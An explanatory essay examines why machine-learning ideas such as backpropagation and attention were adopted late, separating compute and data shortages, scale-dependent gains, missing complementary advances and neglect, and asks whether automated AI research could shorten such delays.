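# Why important machine learning ideas were recognised late, and whether automated research could shorten the delay

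## The two explanations and what each predicts

Almost every modern neural network learns from its errors through backpropagation. Researchers introduced the procedure in the 1970s, but according to LibreTexts' *Introduction* to the subject, the field did not fully appreciate it until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986. Interest then faded. Most computer vision researchers took up neural networks only after 2012, when a network trained by backpropagation cut the error rate in a large object-recognition test from about 25% to 16%, as Hinton recalled in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*.

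Several other ideas that now underlie artificial intelligence were recognised after a similar delay. The reason for the delay matters in practice now that AI systems have begun to run machine learning experiments themselves. If good ideas went unused because people were slow, short-handed or unwilling to look, fast automated experiments could bring today's neglected ideas into use much sooner. Faster experiments will shorten the delay much less if nobody could have told the good ideas from the bad until further advances arrived.

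The *recognition lag* is the time between the first workable publication of an idea and its wide adoption. The *discovery lag* is the time between when an idea could have been found and when someone found it. Backpropagation probably had both. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, control theorists of the 1950s already knew the adjoint method, which calculates how a small early change in a system alters its final state, and generalising it slightly would have given backpropagation. The essay's author is still puzzled that the first neural network researchers missed it, and thinks bad luck is the most likely reason. Frank Rosenblatt, the best known of them, described units with smooth outputs, which the calculus requires, in his 1962 book, but he never trained a network by following the slope of its error.

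### How a network learns and what an experiment costs

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is high enough. Training starts with random weights. The computer feeds in an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and measures the *loss*, or error, which is how far the output is from the right answer.

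One could learn by trial: change one weight slightly, see whether the error falls, keep the change if it does, and go on to the next weight. This works, but very slowly. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the formula and find, in a single pass, how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The computer then moves every weight a little way downhill:

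new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the error, w is the weight, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats the step on one small batch of examples after another. For a network with a million weights, Hinton estimates that this method is about a million times faster than trial and error.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A typical language model needs roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A laboratory's chips and time determine its total compute, which it can use for one large run or many small ones.

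Researchers get around part of this limit with *scaling laws*. They train a series of small models, plot error against compute (or size, or data), and fit a curve, often of the form

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that extra compute does not remove, and α says how steeply the error falls. If the trend holds, the curve predicts the error of a model too expensive to train today.

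The same curves allow a fair comparison between two methods. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is how many times less training compute it needs to match the old method's result. This gain can be the same at every level of compute, or it can grow with compute. A method whose gain grows is a *scale-dependent improvement*, and small tests of it can be badly misleading. In an invented example that leaves out the floor, the old method's error falls as C^(−0.05), the new one's falls as C^(−0.06), and the two are equal at some level of compute. When the old method uses a million times that level, the new one needs ten times less compute to match it. At a thousandth of that level, the new method needs about three times *more* compute to match the old one, and its error is 7% higher at equal compute. A careful researcher with a small machine would therefore drop the new method after testing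 it.

*Automated research* means AI systems proposing, running and interpreting such experiments with little human help. *karpathy/autoresearch* describes Andrej Karpathy's deliberately small version, in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures its error on held-out text. The agent keeps the edit if the error fell and otherwise restores the old code, then tries another edit. It runs about 12 of these experiments an hour, or 100 a night. AI companies give their agents larger tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

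### The case that the field was slow

The first explanation is that earlier researchers had what they needed to recognise the important ideas, or would have had it with more effort and better equipment. On this view, recognition came late because computers and datasets were too small, researchers followed fashion into other topics, and they were slow to act on evidence they already had, which is called *community inertia*.

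The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the most ambitious recent case for this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He argues that mathematicians want understanding, and that settling a long list of conjectures is only a means to it. An AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model for the same money, and it can measure whether it has one without knowing why it works. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory over the last decade and a half. An automated system that tirelessly borrows techniques from neighbouring fields and tests every combination should therefore find a great deal that people overlooked.

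The transformer, the network design behind current language models, appeared in 2017. By then, many researchers had seen the promise of attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on the relevant parts of its input. They knew it could carry information across long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas therefore argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He has not finished the essay that makes the case, and the step may have been less obvious in 2015 than it looks in hindsight. If he is right, though, the two-year delay happened only because nobody combined ideas that were already available.

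The argument also needs a reliable score, because without one the searcher will not know what to keep. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests the error on text held out of training, which any laboratory can measure. He also observes that good methods tend to work well on many tasks. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, for example, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. For reasons like these, he expects superintelligence by 2030.

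### The case that nobody could have known

The second explanation is that an idea's value depends partly on machines, data and other methods that may not exist yet. On this view, researchers who passed over an idea often made a good decision given the evidence they had.

Many examples from the history of science support this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, argued that science has no central method for choosing between theories. He and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, discussed cases in which a theory was accepted decades or centuries before or after its decisive test.

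Most physicists accepted special relativity long before there was a clean test of it. Hendrik Lorentz had its equations before Albert Einstein did, but took them to describe the effects of moving through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. The clean test came around 1940, when physicists counted muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays create high in the atmosphere. The muons decayed much more slowly on the way down than muons at rest do, as they should if their time runs slow. By then most physicists had long sided with Einstein, though Albert Michelson, whose 1887 experiment textbooks often present as the end of the ether, believed in it until he died. Patel supplied an older case of the same kind. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves round the Sun before anyone had measured the shift this should produce in the positions of the stars, which was first done in 1838.

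The hard cases for automated research are those where experiments pointed to the wrong conclusion. Patel's example is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the weights of all atoms are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's followers blamed impurities, then tried fractional multiples, but a better measurement gave 35.46, which weakened their case further. Chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of different weight that no chemical reaction can separate. By Patel's count, 85 years went by before anyone knew this. Repeating the chemistry a thousand times faster would only have made researchers more confident that Prout was wrong.

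Nielsen's favourite pair of examples is Uranus and Mercury. Both planets strayed from their predicted paths, and in both cases astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. They found Neptune near Uranus but no planet near Mercury, because the fault there lay in Newton's theory of gravity. Nobody could tell in advance whether an unseen planet or a faulty theory was to blame, so astronomers had to pursue both possibilities. Nielsen argues from this that turning research into a procedure has a limit. Clever people already apply the methods that worked last time, so they get stuck where those methods fail, and a machine that applies the same methods faster will get stuck there too.

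Some ideas also depended on other discoveries. Natural selection made little sense if the Earth was 6,000 years old, since species would have had to change visibly within a human lifetime. Geologists such as Charles Lyell first had to show that the Earth was hundreds of millions of years old. Nielsen is less sure that quantum computing depended on earlier developments. The founding papers date from the 1980s, after personal computers had drawn attention to computation and physicists had learned to trap single ions, but he thinks John von Neumann could have had the idea in the 1950s. He also says that people pay attention to whichever field is currently succeeding, and calls this "basically fashion". His evidence therefore gives some support to each explanation.

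This carries over to machine learning less than the physics suggests, because machine learning has the score that Lorentz and Einstein lacked. Researchers can train two models with the same compute and see which makes fewer errors on the same unseen text. But the score measures a method at one size, combined with the other methods of its day. A poor result in 1990 could mean that an idea was bad, or that it was good but had too little data. Hinton recalls that backpropagation was "basically a disappointment" in the 1980s, and that most of the reasons people then gave were wrong. Many blamed local optima, settings of the weights from which no small change helps, but later work with larger networks showed that these were not the problem. Machine learning therefore does have counterparts to Prout's chlorine, and the second explanation still applies there in this narrower form.

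### Why missing compute sits badly with the first explanation

Automated researchers add labour and attention but not chips, so they would not solve the problem of small computers. People who hold the first explanation usually list that problem next to fashion and inertia, as if automation would deal with all three.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to consider a scenario in which thirty digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times faster than a person. This gives 900 times as much research labour, but with the same chips, the compute per hour of labour falls to 1/900 of what it was. Forethought concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would likely be a bottleneck. An idea that needed a bigger machine in 1990 would still have had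 to wait for one, even with 900 times as much research labour.

Recent evidence is harder to interpret. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that researchers do not become 100 times more productive when a model writes far more code than a person could, because other parts of the work hold them up. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any earlier month since it began counting in January 2025, but The Rundown AI points out that its supply of compute had also grown. By contrast, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the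 reason. Labour therefore does matter, at least in a company that already has a very large stock of chips.

More labour can also get more out of existing chips. Better code wastes fewer operations, and a well-designed experiment may answer in one run a question that would take a careless one ten. Hinton remarks that inconvenient compute "isn't much use". In 2009, two of his graduate students used a set of graphics processors, chips designed for drawing images, to train a speech network that slightly beat the product of 30 years of work. More researchers would have helped where suitable chips were on sale but nobody had programmed them for the job.

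Similarly, some advances in data come from machine learning research, while others depend on laboratory measurements. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine learning researchers work on at their desks. The protein-structure model AlphaFold, however, learned from about 180,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, at a cost that Nielsen puts at several billion dollars. Faster machine learning experiments would not have produced those measurements.

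### Four causes in place of two explanations

Hinton's recollections mix several causes of late recognition. In the Turing lecture he calls the growth of compute the deciding factor and gives much of the credit to the people who built large labelled datasets. He also lists technical advances from 2005 to 2009 that made backpropagation work better. He then describes a computer vision conference that rejected a paper with record results, where one reviewer objected that the paper taught nothing about vision because the network had learned everything. The abstract of his earlier talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, lists only the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights. All of these explanations may be true, but they have very different consequences for automated research, so it helps to separate them into four causes.

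*Too little compute or data* means that nobody at the time could have produced the convincing result at a price anyone could pay.

*Gains invisible in small experiments* means that someone could afford the large experiment, but the small experiments normally used to justify it showed no gain or a loss.

*Missing complementary advances* covers ideas that yielded little because they needed another idea, dataset, tool or machine that did not yet exist, such as a better way to set the starting weights. A shortage of computing power or training examples belongs under the first cause.

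*Neglect of available evidence* means someone had already shown the gain publicly, using reasonable resources, and most researchers did not act on it.

| Cause of the delay | What the historical record should show | Would faster experimentation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little compute or data | The convincing result cost more than any laboratory of the day could spend. Adoption follows soon after the price falls or the dataset appears. | Mostly no. It helps where labour can make existing chips usable, cut waste or improve the data. |
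| Gains invisible in small experiments | A rerun of the old experiment at its old size still shows little or no gain. The gain grows with compute. | In part. A series of runs at several sizes can reveal the trend, unless the gain starts only beyond the sizes anyone can afford. |
| Missing complementary advances | The idea does little in a system of its own period, even with modern compute, and much more once the later part is added. Several groups take it up or reinvent it soon after that part arrives. | Only if experiments can find the missing part too. |
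| Neglect of available evidence | Clear, affordable results were already in print. Adoption comes years later, with no new machine, dataset or method to explain the timing. | Yes, if the automated researchers weigh old results better than people did. More results alone would join the unread pile. |

The first explanation is strongest in the last row, and the second is strongest in the row above it. Neither fully accounts for the top two rows. The result in the second row depends largely on how the experimenter works. Karpathy's agent judges every change by a five-minute run, so it would discard the new method in the invented example above, but an agent that fitted a curve through runs of several sizes might keep it.

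Real cases will rarely fit one row. A flat result from a single old experiment is consistent with both the second and third causes, and rerunning the old method with far more compute and none of the later additions would help separate them. Several causes can also hold back the same idea, so that removing one still leaves another in the way. In 1975, a faster computer would not have helped a researcher who had never heard of backpropagation, and learning about it would have helped little without labelled photographs to train on. The quantity to estimate for each cause is therefore how much sooner the field would have adopted the idea if that cause alone had been absent. Where two causes were each enough to hold an idea back, the estimate for either one is close to zero.

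## Deciding when a delay began and ended

To estimate how much sooner a field could have adopted an idea, we need to know how long it took, which requires a start date and an end date. In machine learning, people can usually dispute both. The start date depends on which early version counts as the same idea, and on whether the delay began when the idea was published or when someone showed it working. The end date depends on how many people must take up the idea before it counts as recognised.

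### Backpropagation

Three publications could mark the start of the delay. Seppo Linnainmaa described the backward pass in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He wanted to know how small rounding errors in a long calculation add up in the final answer, and his procedure works backwards from that answer to find how much the answer depends on each intermediate step. Training a neural network requires the same computation, but Linnainmaa wrote in Finnish and was not thinking about networks. Paul Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, *Beyond Regression*, presented the method as a way to fit forecasting models in the behavioural sciences, and in 1982 he published its application to neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in *Nature* in 1986 that a network trained this way develops its own useful features in the layers between input and output.

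The end could be 1986, when neural network researchers took the method up, or 2012, when most computer vision researchers did.

| Start of the clock | Lag to 1986 | Lag to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | 16 years | 42 years |
| Werbos, 1974 | 12 years | 38 years |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 0 years | 26 years |

Counting from the 1986 paper gives a lag of zero, which is the least useful figure because that paper ended the delay. Counting from Linnainmaa's work in 1970 starts too early if the recognition lag begins with the first *workable* publication. A fair test of "workable" is whether a competent reader could have trained a network from the text without inventing anything further. Linnainmaa's readers would still have had to realise that a network's error is a calculation like any other, so the years until somebody made that connection belong to the discovery lag.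 Werbos's 1974 thesis is a borderline case and his 1982 paper passes, which gives a recognition lag of 4 to 12 years if it ended in 1986.

Moving the end date makes a larger difference because it changes what "recognition" means. A delay ending in 1986 measures how long news of the method took to spread, while one ending in 2012 measures how long the method took to beat the alternatives on a task people cared about.

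### What the 1991 network computed

Attention is usually dated from a paper on translation that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio posted in September 2014. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers and produced the translation from that list. Bahdanau and his colleagues gave their network access to every word of the original sentence. For each word of the translation, the network calculated how much weight to give each original word.

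Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was at the Technical University of Munich in the early 1990s, puts the start of the delay 23 years earlier. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes two networks. The *slow* network learns by backpropagation, for which the paper cites Werbos's thesis. At each moment it outputs changes to the weights of the *fast* network, which gives the answer. The fast weights therefore serve as a short-term memory of earlier inputs.

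To set every fast weight separately, the slow network needs one output per weight. Schmidhuber also proposed a cheaper rule. The slow network has one output for each unit where a fast connection starts and one for each unit where a connection ends, and it changes the weight between units a and b by the product of the two:

change in w(a,b) = s(a) × s(b)

A fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and under this rule 2,000 numbers are enough to adjust all of them.

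The link to the transformer comes from a piece of algebra. In a transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a *key* k that describes it, a *value* v that carries its information, and a *query* q that describes what it is looking for. The network scores every word so far by multiplying its key with the current query, entry by entry, and adding up. A function called *softmax* then exaggerates the differences between the scores and turns them into shares that sum to one, and the output is the mix of values in those shares. Without softmax, the order of the sums can change:

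Σ v(k · q) = (Σ v kᵀ) q = W q

On the left, the network compares the query with every stored key. On the right, it keeps a single grid of weights, W. As each word arrives, it adds the product of value and key to W, and it multiplies W by the query. The update to W is Schmidhuber's product rule. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) formally established the equivalence. Schmidhuber had a personal stake in the result, but anyone can check the algebra.

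Softmax can make retrieval much more accurate when keys overlap, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a memory holds the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 9 under the key (0, 1). Without softmax, the grid is (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Adding the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the grid to (6.2, 10.6), and the same query returns 6.2 because the new key overlaps with the first one. With softmax and a query ten times as large, the scores are 10, 0 and 6, the first item gets 98% of the weight, and the answer is 4.95. Without softmax, enlarging the query only multiplies the wrong answer by ten.

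*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) concludes that, in general, a growing list of keys and values is no more powerful than a grid of fixed size unless there is a sharp way to pick out one memory among many. The computation needed for the linear version grows in proportion to the length of the text, while for softmax attention it grows with the square of the length. In practice, though, the basic linear transformer performs far worse than one with softmax attention.

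The network that Schmidhuber tested was less like a transformer than the algebra suggests. It squeezed every fast weight into the range from 0 to 1 after each change, so the memory was not a plain sum. The fast network received the raw input, whereas a transformer learns how to form queries from its input. One of the paper's two training methods needed a number of operations at every time step proportional to the number of fast weights times the number of slow weights, which is on the order of a trillion for two networks of a million weights each.

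The tests were tiny. Klaus Bergner, a student, ran two of them, each with three fast weights. In the first, the network received a stream of events called A, B and C and had to switch its output on at the first B after the latest A, however long the gap. In the second, it had to remember which of three parking slots a driver had left a car in, despite random distracting signals. The network learned both tasks. This shows that a network can learn what to write into a fast memory, but leaves open whether such a memory could handle anything as large as a language.

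### Schmidhuber's claim and the replies to it

Schmidhuber's retrospective *Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom*, published in June 2026 with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI, dates the product rule to a technical report of 26 March 1991. It calls the system the first kind of transformer, 26 years before the paper that introduced the name. In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier accepts the mathematical ancestry and agrees that later authors should have cited it. But akmaier replies that the 2017 paper combined softmax attention with many attention operations side by side, information about word order, normalisation, a training recipe and calculations arranged to suit the chips, and that this combination worked on real text. In fairness to the 1991 work, akmaier adds that computing was then so expensive that many demonstrations which now look natural were out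 of reach.

Schmidhuber's rule is that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it. This is sensible for citations, but it does not determine when the recognition lag began, because a publication can deserve a citation for its mathematics even if readers would still have needed to do a lot of work to turn it into something they could use.

Equivalence is also an unreliable standard for dating the start of the delay, because matching formulas appeared before 1991. Irie and Gershman point out that Teuvo Kohonen's "correlation matrix memory" of 1972 already stored pairs by adding up products and retrieved them by multiplication. They trace the algebra to 1964, when Aizerman and colleagues used it to relate the perceptron, an early one-layer network, to methods that compare each new example with stored ones. Anyone who dates attention to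 1991 because the formulas match needs a reason not to date it to 1964. The best available reason is that Schmidhuber's slow network *learned* what to store, which the earlier fast-weight proposals had not managed. But if a new ingredient can justify a later start date, softmax and the rest of the 2017 design can justify starting in 2017.

### Five months or 29 years

The end of the attention lag is just as uncertain. In February 2015, five months after the translation paper, researchers in Montreal and Toronto used attention to caption images. Two of them, Cho and Bengio, had also co-written the translation paper, so counting this as recognition is very generous. Google added attention to its translation service in autumn 2016. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* dates GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's large language models built on the transformer, to June 2018 and GPT-2 to February 2019.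 GPT-3 came in mid-2020.

| Start of the clock | To image captions, February 2015 | To GPT-1, June 2018 | To GPT-3, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, March 1991 | 24 years | 27 years | 29 years |
| Attention for translation, September 2014 | 5 months | almost 4 years | almost 6 years |
| The transformer, June 2017 | none | 1 year | 3 years |

Even the last column may give the wrong end date for the delay. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", and that most readers were disappointed that a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 had only moderately better scores. Gwern had argued for larger models at the time and had reason to remember the scoffing. If this recollection is right, readers in 2020 doubted the value of scale, which is a separate idea from attention and has its own recognition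 lag. Adding that lag to the one for attention counts one delay as part of another.

The first row has a different problem, because Bahdanau and his colleagues developed attention while working on translation and did not need the 1991 paper. The 24 years before the image captions therefore measure how long the field took to discover something similar again, not how long it took to recognise the idea by reading the old paper and acting on it. When researchers reinvent an idea without the original paper, that paper has made little difference to the timing.

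The start date also strongly affects which cause seems responsible for a delay. Measured from 1991, the attention lag includes most of the growth in computing, the arrival of huge text collections and a series of improvements in training, so almost any of these could explain it. Measured from 2014, it covers only a few years in which most of the ingredients were present, so missing hardware can explain much less of it. A 1991 start can therefore be used to argue either that researchers overlooked the idea or that they had to wait.

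The most informative starting point for measuring slow recognition is the first publication that showed the method working on a task researchers already cared about. The delay should end when most people working on that kind of task used the method. By this standard, attention in translation took about two years, starting in September 2014. The long delay from 1991 was mostly a delay in finding a version that worked.

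### Could someone have built the transformer in 2015?

In November 2026, Patel reported Sholto Douglas's argument that the transformer could have come two years earlier. Douglas's argument concerns the discovery lag, because nobody had published a transformer by 2015 and so researchers had nothing to overlook.

One way to check the argument is to look at when the transformer's parts appeared. By June 2015, attention was nine months old. A transformer also needs *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks remain trainable. A version with adjustable gates, called highway networks, appeared in May 2015, and the plain version the transformer uses followed in December. *Layer normalisation*, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, dates from 2016. So do two of the papers Irie and Gershman cite for self-attention, in which a network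 applies attention within a single text and not just between an original and its translation.

Anyone assembling the transformer only from published parts would therefore have had to wait until 2016, which cuts the discovery lag to about a year. Douglas can still be right about 2015 if highway networks and some other form of normalisation would have been enough, or if the missing parts were easy to invent. Training a transformer built from parts available in mid-2015 would test the first condition. The second is harder to test, because everyone who might try to invent the missing parts already knows what they are.

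The length of a delay depends largely on what it means to say that people could have had an idea earlier. Economists and historians of technology face the same difficulty with ideas that seem to have arrived late. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives randomised clinical trials as an example of something people could have done much earlier, but notes that closer study sometimes shows a necessary precursor was missing. To estimate delays systematically, the writer Brian Potter had the AI model Claude estimate when each of 190 major inventions became possible. According to Marcellus' *How long do we wait for new inventions*, Potter counted an invention as possible once someone could have built a working example, whether or not it would have been useful. By that definition, surgical masks were possible thousands of years ago, though nobody had a reason to wear one before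 the germ theory of disease.

For each invention, Potter asked a model for the earliest plausible date, allowing the inventor some luck, and the date by which the invention would have been straightforward. (Roughly) Daily reports that for 75% of the 60 inventions after 1900, the straightforward date fell no more than ten years before the actual one. A gap of one or two years for the transformer would be unremarkable among these inventions. But the model's training data included when each invention actually appeared, so its estimates are better for ranking the gaps than for measuring them.

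### The ideas that nobody counts

Potter's list contains only things that have been invented. It leaves out any invention that became possible in 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet, and so leaves out a gap of more than 75 years. The same happens with recognition. If a method from 2015 takes 30 years to catch on, it will not enter the statistics until 2045. Recent lags therefore look shorter than they are, which may account for part of any apparent speeding-up.

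A second kind of selection makes past researchers look worse than they were. Histories of machine learning start from today's successful methods and trace them back. Schmidhuber's retrospective, for example, links reports from 1991 to today's best-known designs. This approach leaves out reports that didn't lead to a famous method, but researchers in 1991 had to choose among all the reports.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 new ideas, of which 10 will turn out to be important. An early experiment gives a good result for 8 of those 10, and also for 10% of the other 990. A historian who looks only at the 10 important ideas finds that 8 had promising early results, and concludes that the field ignored clear evidence. But researchers at the time saw 107 promising results, 99 of them misleading, so each promising idea had only about a 7% chance of being important. To judge whether the researchers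 were careless, the historian also needs to know how the unimportant ideas did in the same tests, which hardly anyone goes back to check.

Hindsight adds to the problem by making the successful path look like the only one. Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the transformer step by step from the simplest language models, which count short runs of words. This would be a good way to teach the design because each step would have a reason. But a researcher in 2015 would have faced many reasonable steps at every stage, with no way of knowing which sequence would succeed.

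A reader who went by the results of Schmidhuber's 1991 experiments would have picked the direct rule over the product rule, which is now famous as the ancestor of the transformer. With the direct rule, which uses one output for each fast weight, the network learned the task with the events A, B and C within 300 time steps, while it needed up to 800 with the product rule. For the parking task, the paper reports only the direct rule. However, the two runs on the first task used different step sizes, and the paper does explain that the product rule needs fewer outputs in large networks.

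## Checking whether the computers and data of the day were enough

Once the start and end of a delay are dated, a shortage of computers or data is the easiest cause to check, because the speeds and prices of old machines are known. In computer vision, the long wait for backpropagation ended when AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 object-recognition test. If an ordinary laboratory could have paid for the same training run in 1995, a lack of computers does not explain why nobody did it then.

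### Dating the first affordable run

The calculation starts with the training compute of the convincing result, C. Dividing C by the time a laboratory is willing to wait, T, gives the speed its machine must sustain. Multiplying that speed by its price p in an earlier year gives the cost of a suitable machine in that year:

cost = (C ÷ T) × p

The affordable year is the first year in which this cost fits a normal laboratory's budget. The speed must be what the machine sustains on this job, which is often well below the maker's advertised maximum. For data, the number of labelled examples replaces C ÷ T, and the cost of collecting and labelling one example replaces p.

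*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives two ways to estimate C: count the arithmetic in the network, or work backwards from the hardware and the training time. Both methods can be applied to AlexNet. Its training set held about 1.2 million photographs, and each was used 90 times. Passing one photograph forward through the network takes roughly 0.73 billion multiplications and as many additions, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes 4.4 billion operations each time a photograph is used and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ in total, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database.

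The training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to video game players for about $500 each. To do 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time, the two cards must have averaged about a trillion operations per second. That is a third of their combined maximum, which is believable, so the two methods agree.

### AlexNet on older machines

A good workstation in 1999 had a 550 MHz Pentium III processor, which probably reached at most about 1.09 billion operations per second in practice. Training AlexNet at that speed would have taken 14 years.

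The result is very different for larger machines. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), a paper from 2000 that went online much later, describes a cluster called Bunyip with 196 of the same processors. It cost $150,913 and sustained 163.3 billion operations per second while training a neural network by backpropagation. At that speed, AlexNet's training run would take 33 days.

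| Machine | Sustained speed (operations per second) | Time for AlexNet's training run | Time with the methods of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation, 1989 | about 250,000 | 60,000 years | 1,400 years |
| IBM's GF11 supercomputer, about 1990 | 4 to 5 billion | 3 to 4 years | about a month |
| One Pentium III, 1999 | 1.09 billion | 14 years | 4 months |
| Bunyip cluster, 2000 | 163 billion | 33 days | 18 hours |
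| System X supercomputer, 2003 | 12 trillion | 11 hours | 15 minutes |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days | 3 hours |

Two of these speeds need qualification. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (2018), which also went online decades after the work, reports 901 million connections per second on 356 processors. The speed in the table is based on an assumed four to six operations per connection. System X, which Virginia Tech assembled from 1,100 Apple computers for $5.2 million, reached its speed on a standard benchmark. Backpropagation would have run more slowly, but even at a tenth of that speed the run would take less than five days.

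Compute therefore stopped being the obstacle in about 2000, by the strict standard that it counts as one only if no laboratory could have paid for the result. A normal laboratory had to wait longer, because at Bunyip's price of 92 cents per million operations per second, a machine able to train AlexNet in a month would have cost about $168,000. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) estimates that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, the price of the machine falls to $10,000 between 2004 and 2006.

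But hardly anyone gets a new kind of network right on the first full-size attempt. If the project needs ten such runs in the same month, an ordinary laboratory could not have afforded it until sometime between 2007 and 2011, only one to five years before AlexNet. The assumed budget and number of runs affect this date more than the exact value of C, since doubling C moves it by no more than 18 months.

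### How later methods change the date

The last column of the table uses a result from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained published image networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. With those methods, a single Pentium III could have matched AlexNet in about four months. Better methods could therefore have made up for part of the shortage of compute in 1999.

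This calculation is generous about what researchers could have done in 1999. The factor of 44 covers only the final training run, not the many experiments researchers ran on much faster machines to find the better methods. The newest network in the comparison came from an automated search over possible designs. The factor also depends on when training stops. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Old processors might also have run the newer designs less efficiently.

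The adjustment can also go the other way. A researcher in 2000 knew less than Krizhevsky did in 2012, so scaling up the networks of 2000 to match AlexNet would have taken more than 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to reach a new ability may need at least a hundred times less compute than its predecessors would have, though they did not try to measure this. Any estimate of the year a system became affordable assumes a particular set of methods, and an estimate based on AlexNet's compute assumes those of 2012.

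### The compute that researchers left unused

Machines able to train larger networks existed well before most researchers tried to train them. GF11's test network, which learned to turn written English into speech sounds, had 13,826 connections and 12,022 training examples. At the measured speed, the machine processed the whole training set in about a fifth of a second. Bunyip's longest run used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, a fifteenth of AlexNet's total. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) puts the record-setting models of 2009 at only about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, a hundredth of what Bunyip had used nine years earlier.

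According to the same paper, the compute used in record-setting models doubled about every 20 months between 1952 and 2009, and about every 7 months from 2009 to 2016. Growth sped up because researchers began to buy more chips and use them better, not because chips started improving three times as fast. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Some of the earlier shortage of compute therefore arose because people did not think neural networks were worth spending more on.

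A large amount of compute did not guarantee a convincing result either. In July 2012, two months before AlexNet, Google published a network that learned to pick out cats and faces from unlabelled video frames. Epoch AI estimates that training this network took 6.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly more than AlexNet. AlexNet, however, was trained on labelled images and won a contest in which everyone could compare the scores.

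### Where the photographs came from

ImageNet, the collection behind the contest, contains more than 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Its makers gathered the photographs from the web and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check what each one showed. The annual contest began in 2010 and used a subset with 1,000 categories, including the 1.2 million photographs used to train AlexNet.

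A laboratory in the 1990s could have done the labelling. If three people each spend two seconds checking every photograph, 1.2 million photographs take 2,000 hours in total, or about one working year for one person. If they reject half of the candidates, the work takes twice as long. Getting the photographs would have been harder. A laboratory in 1995 would have needed hundreds of digital pictures of each of a thousand kinds of object, and the web did not yet hold them in an easily searchable form. Google's image search opened in 2001 and Mechanical Turk in 2005, so a reasonable guess is that a small team could first have built such a collection in the mid-2000s, about five years before the contest.

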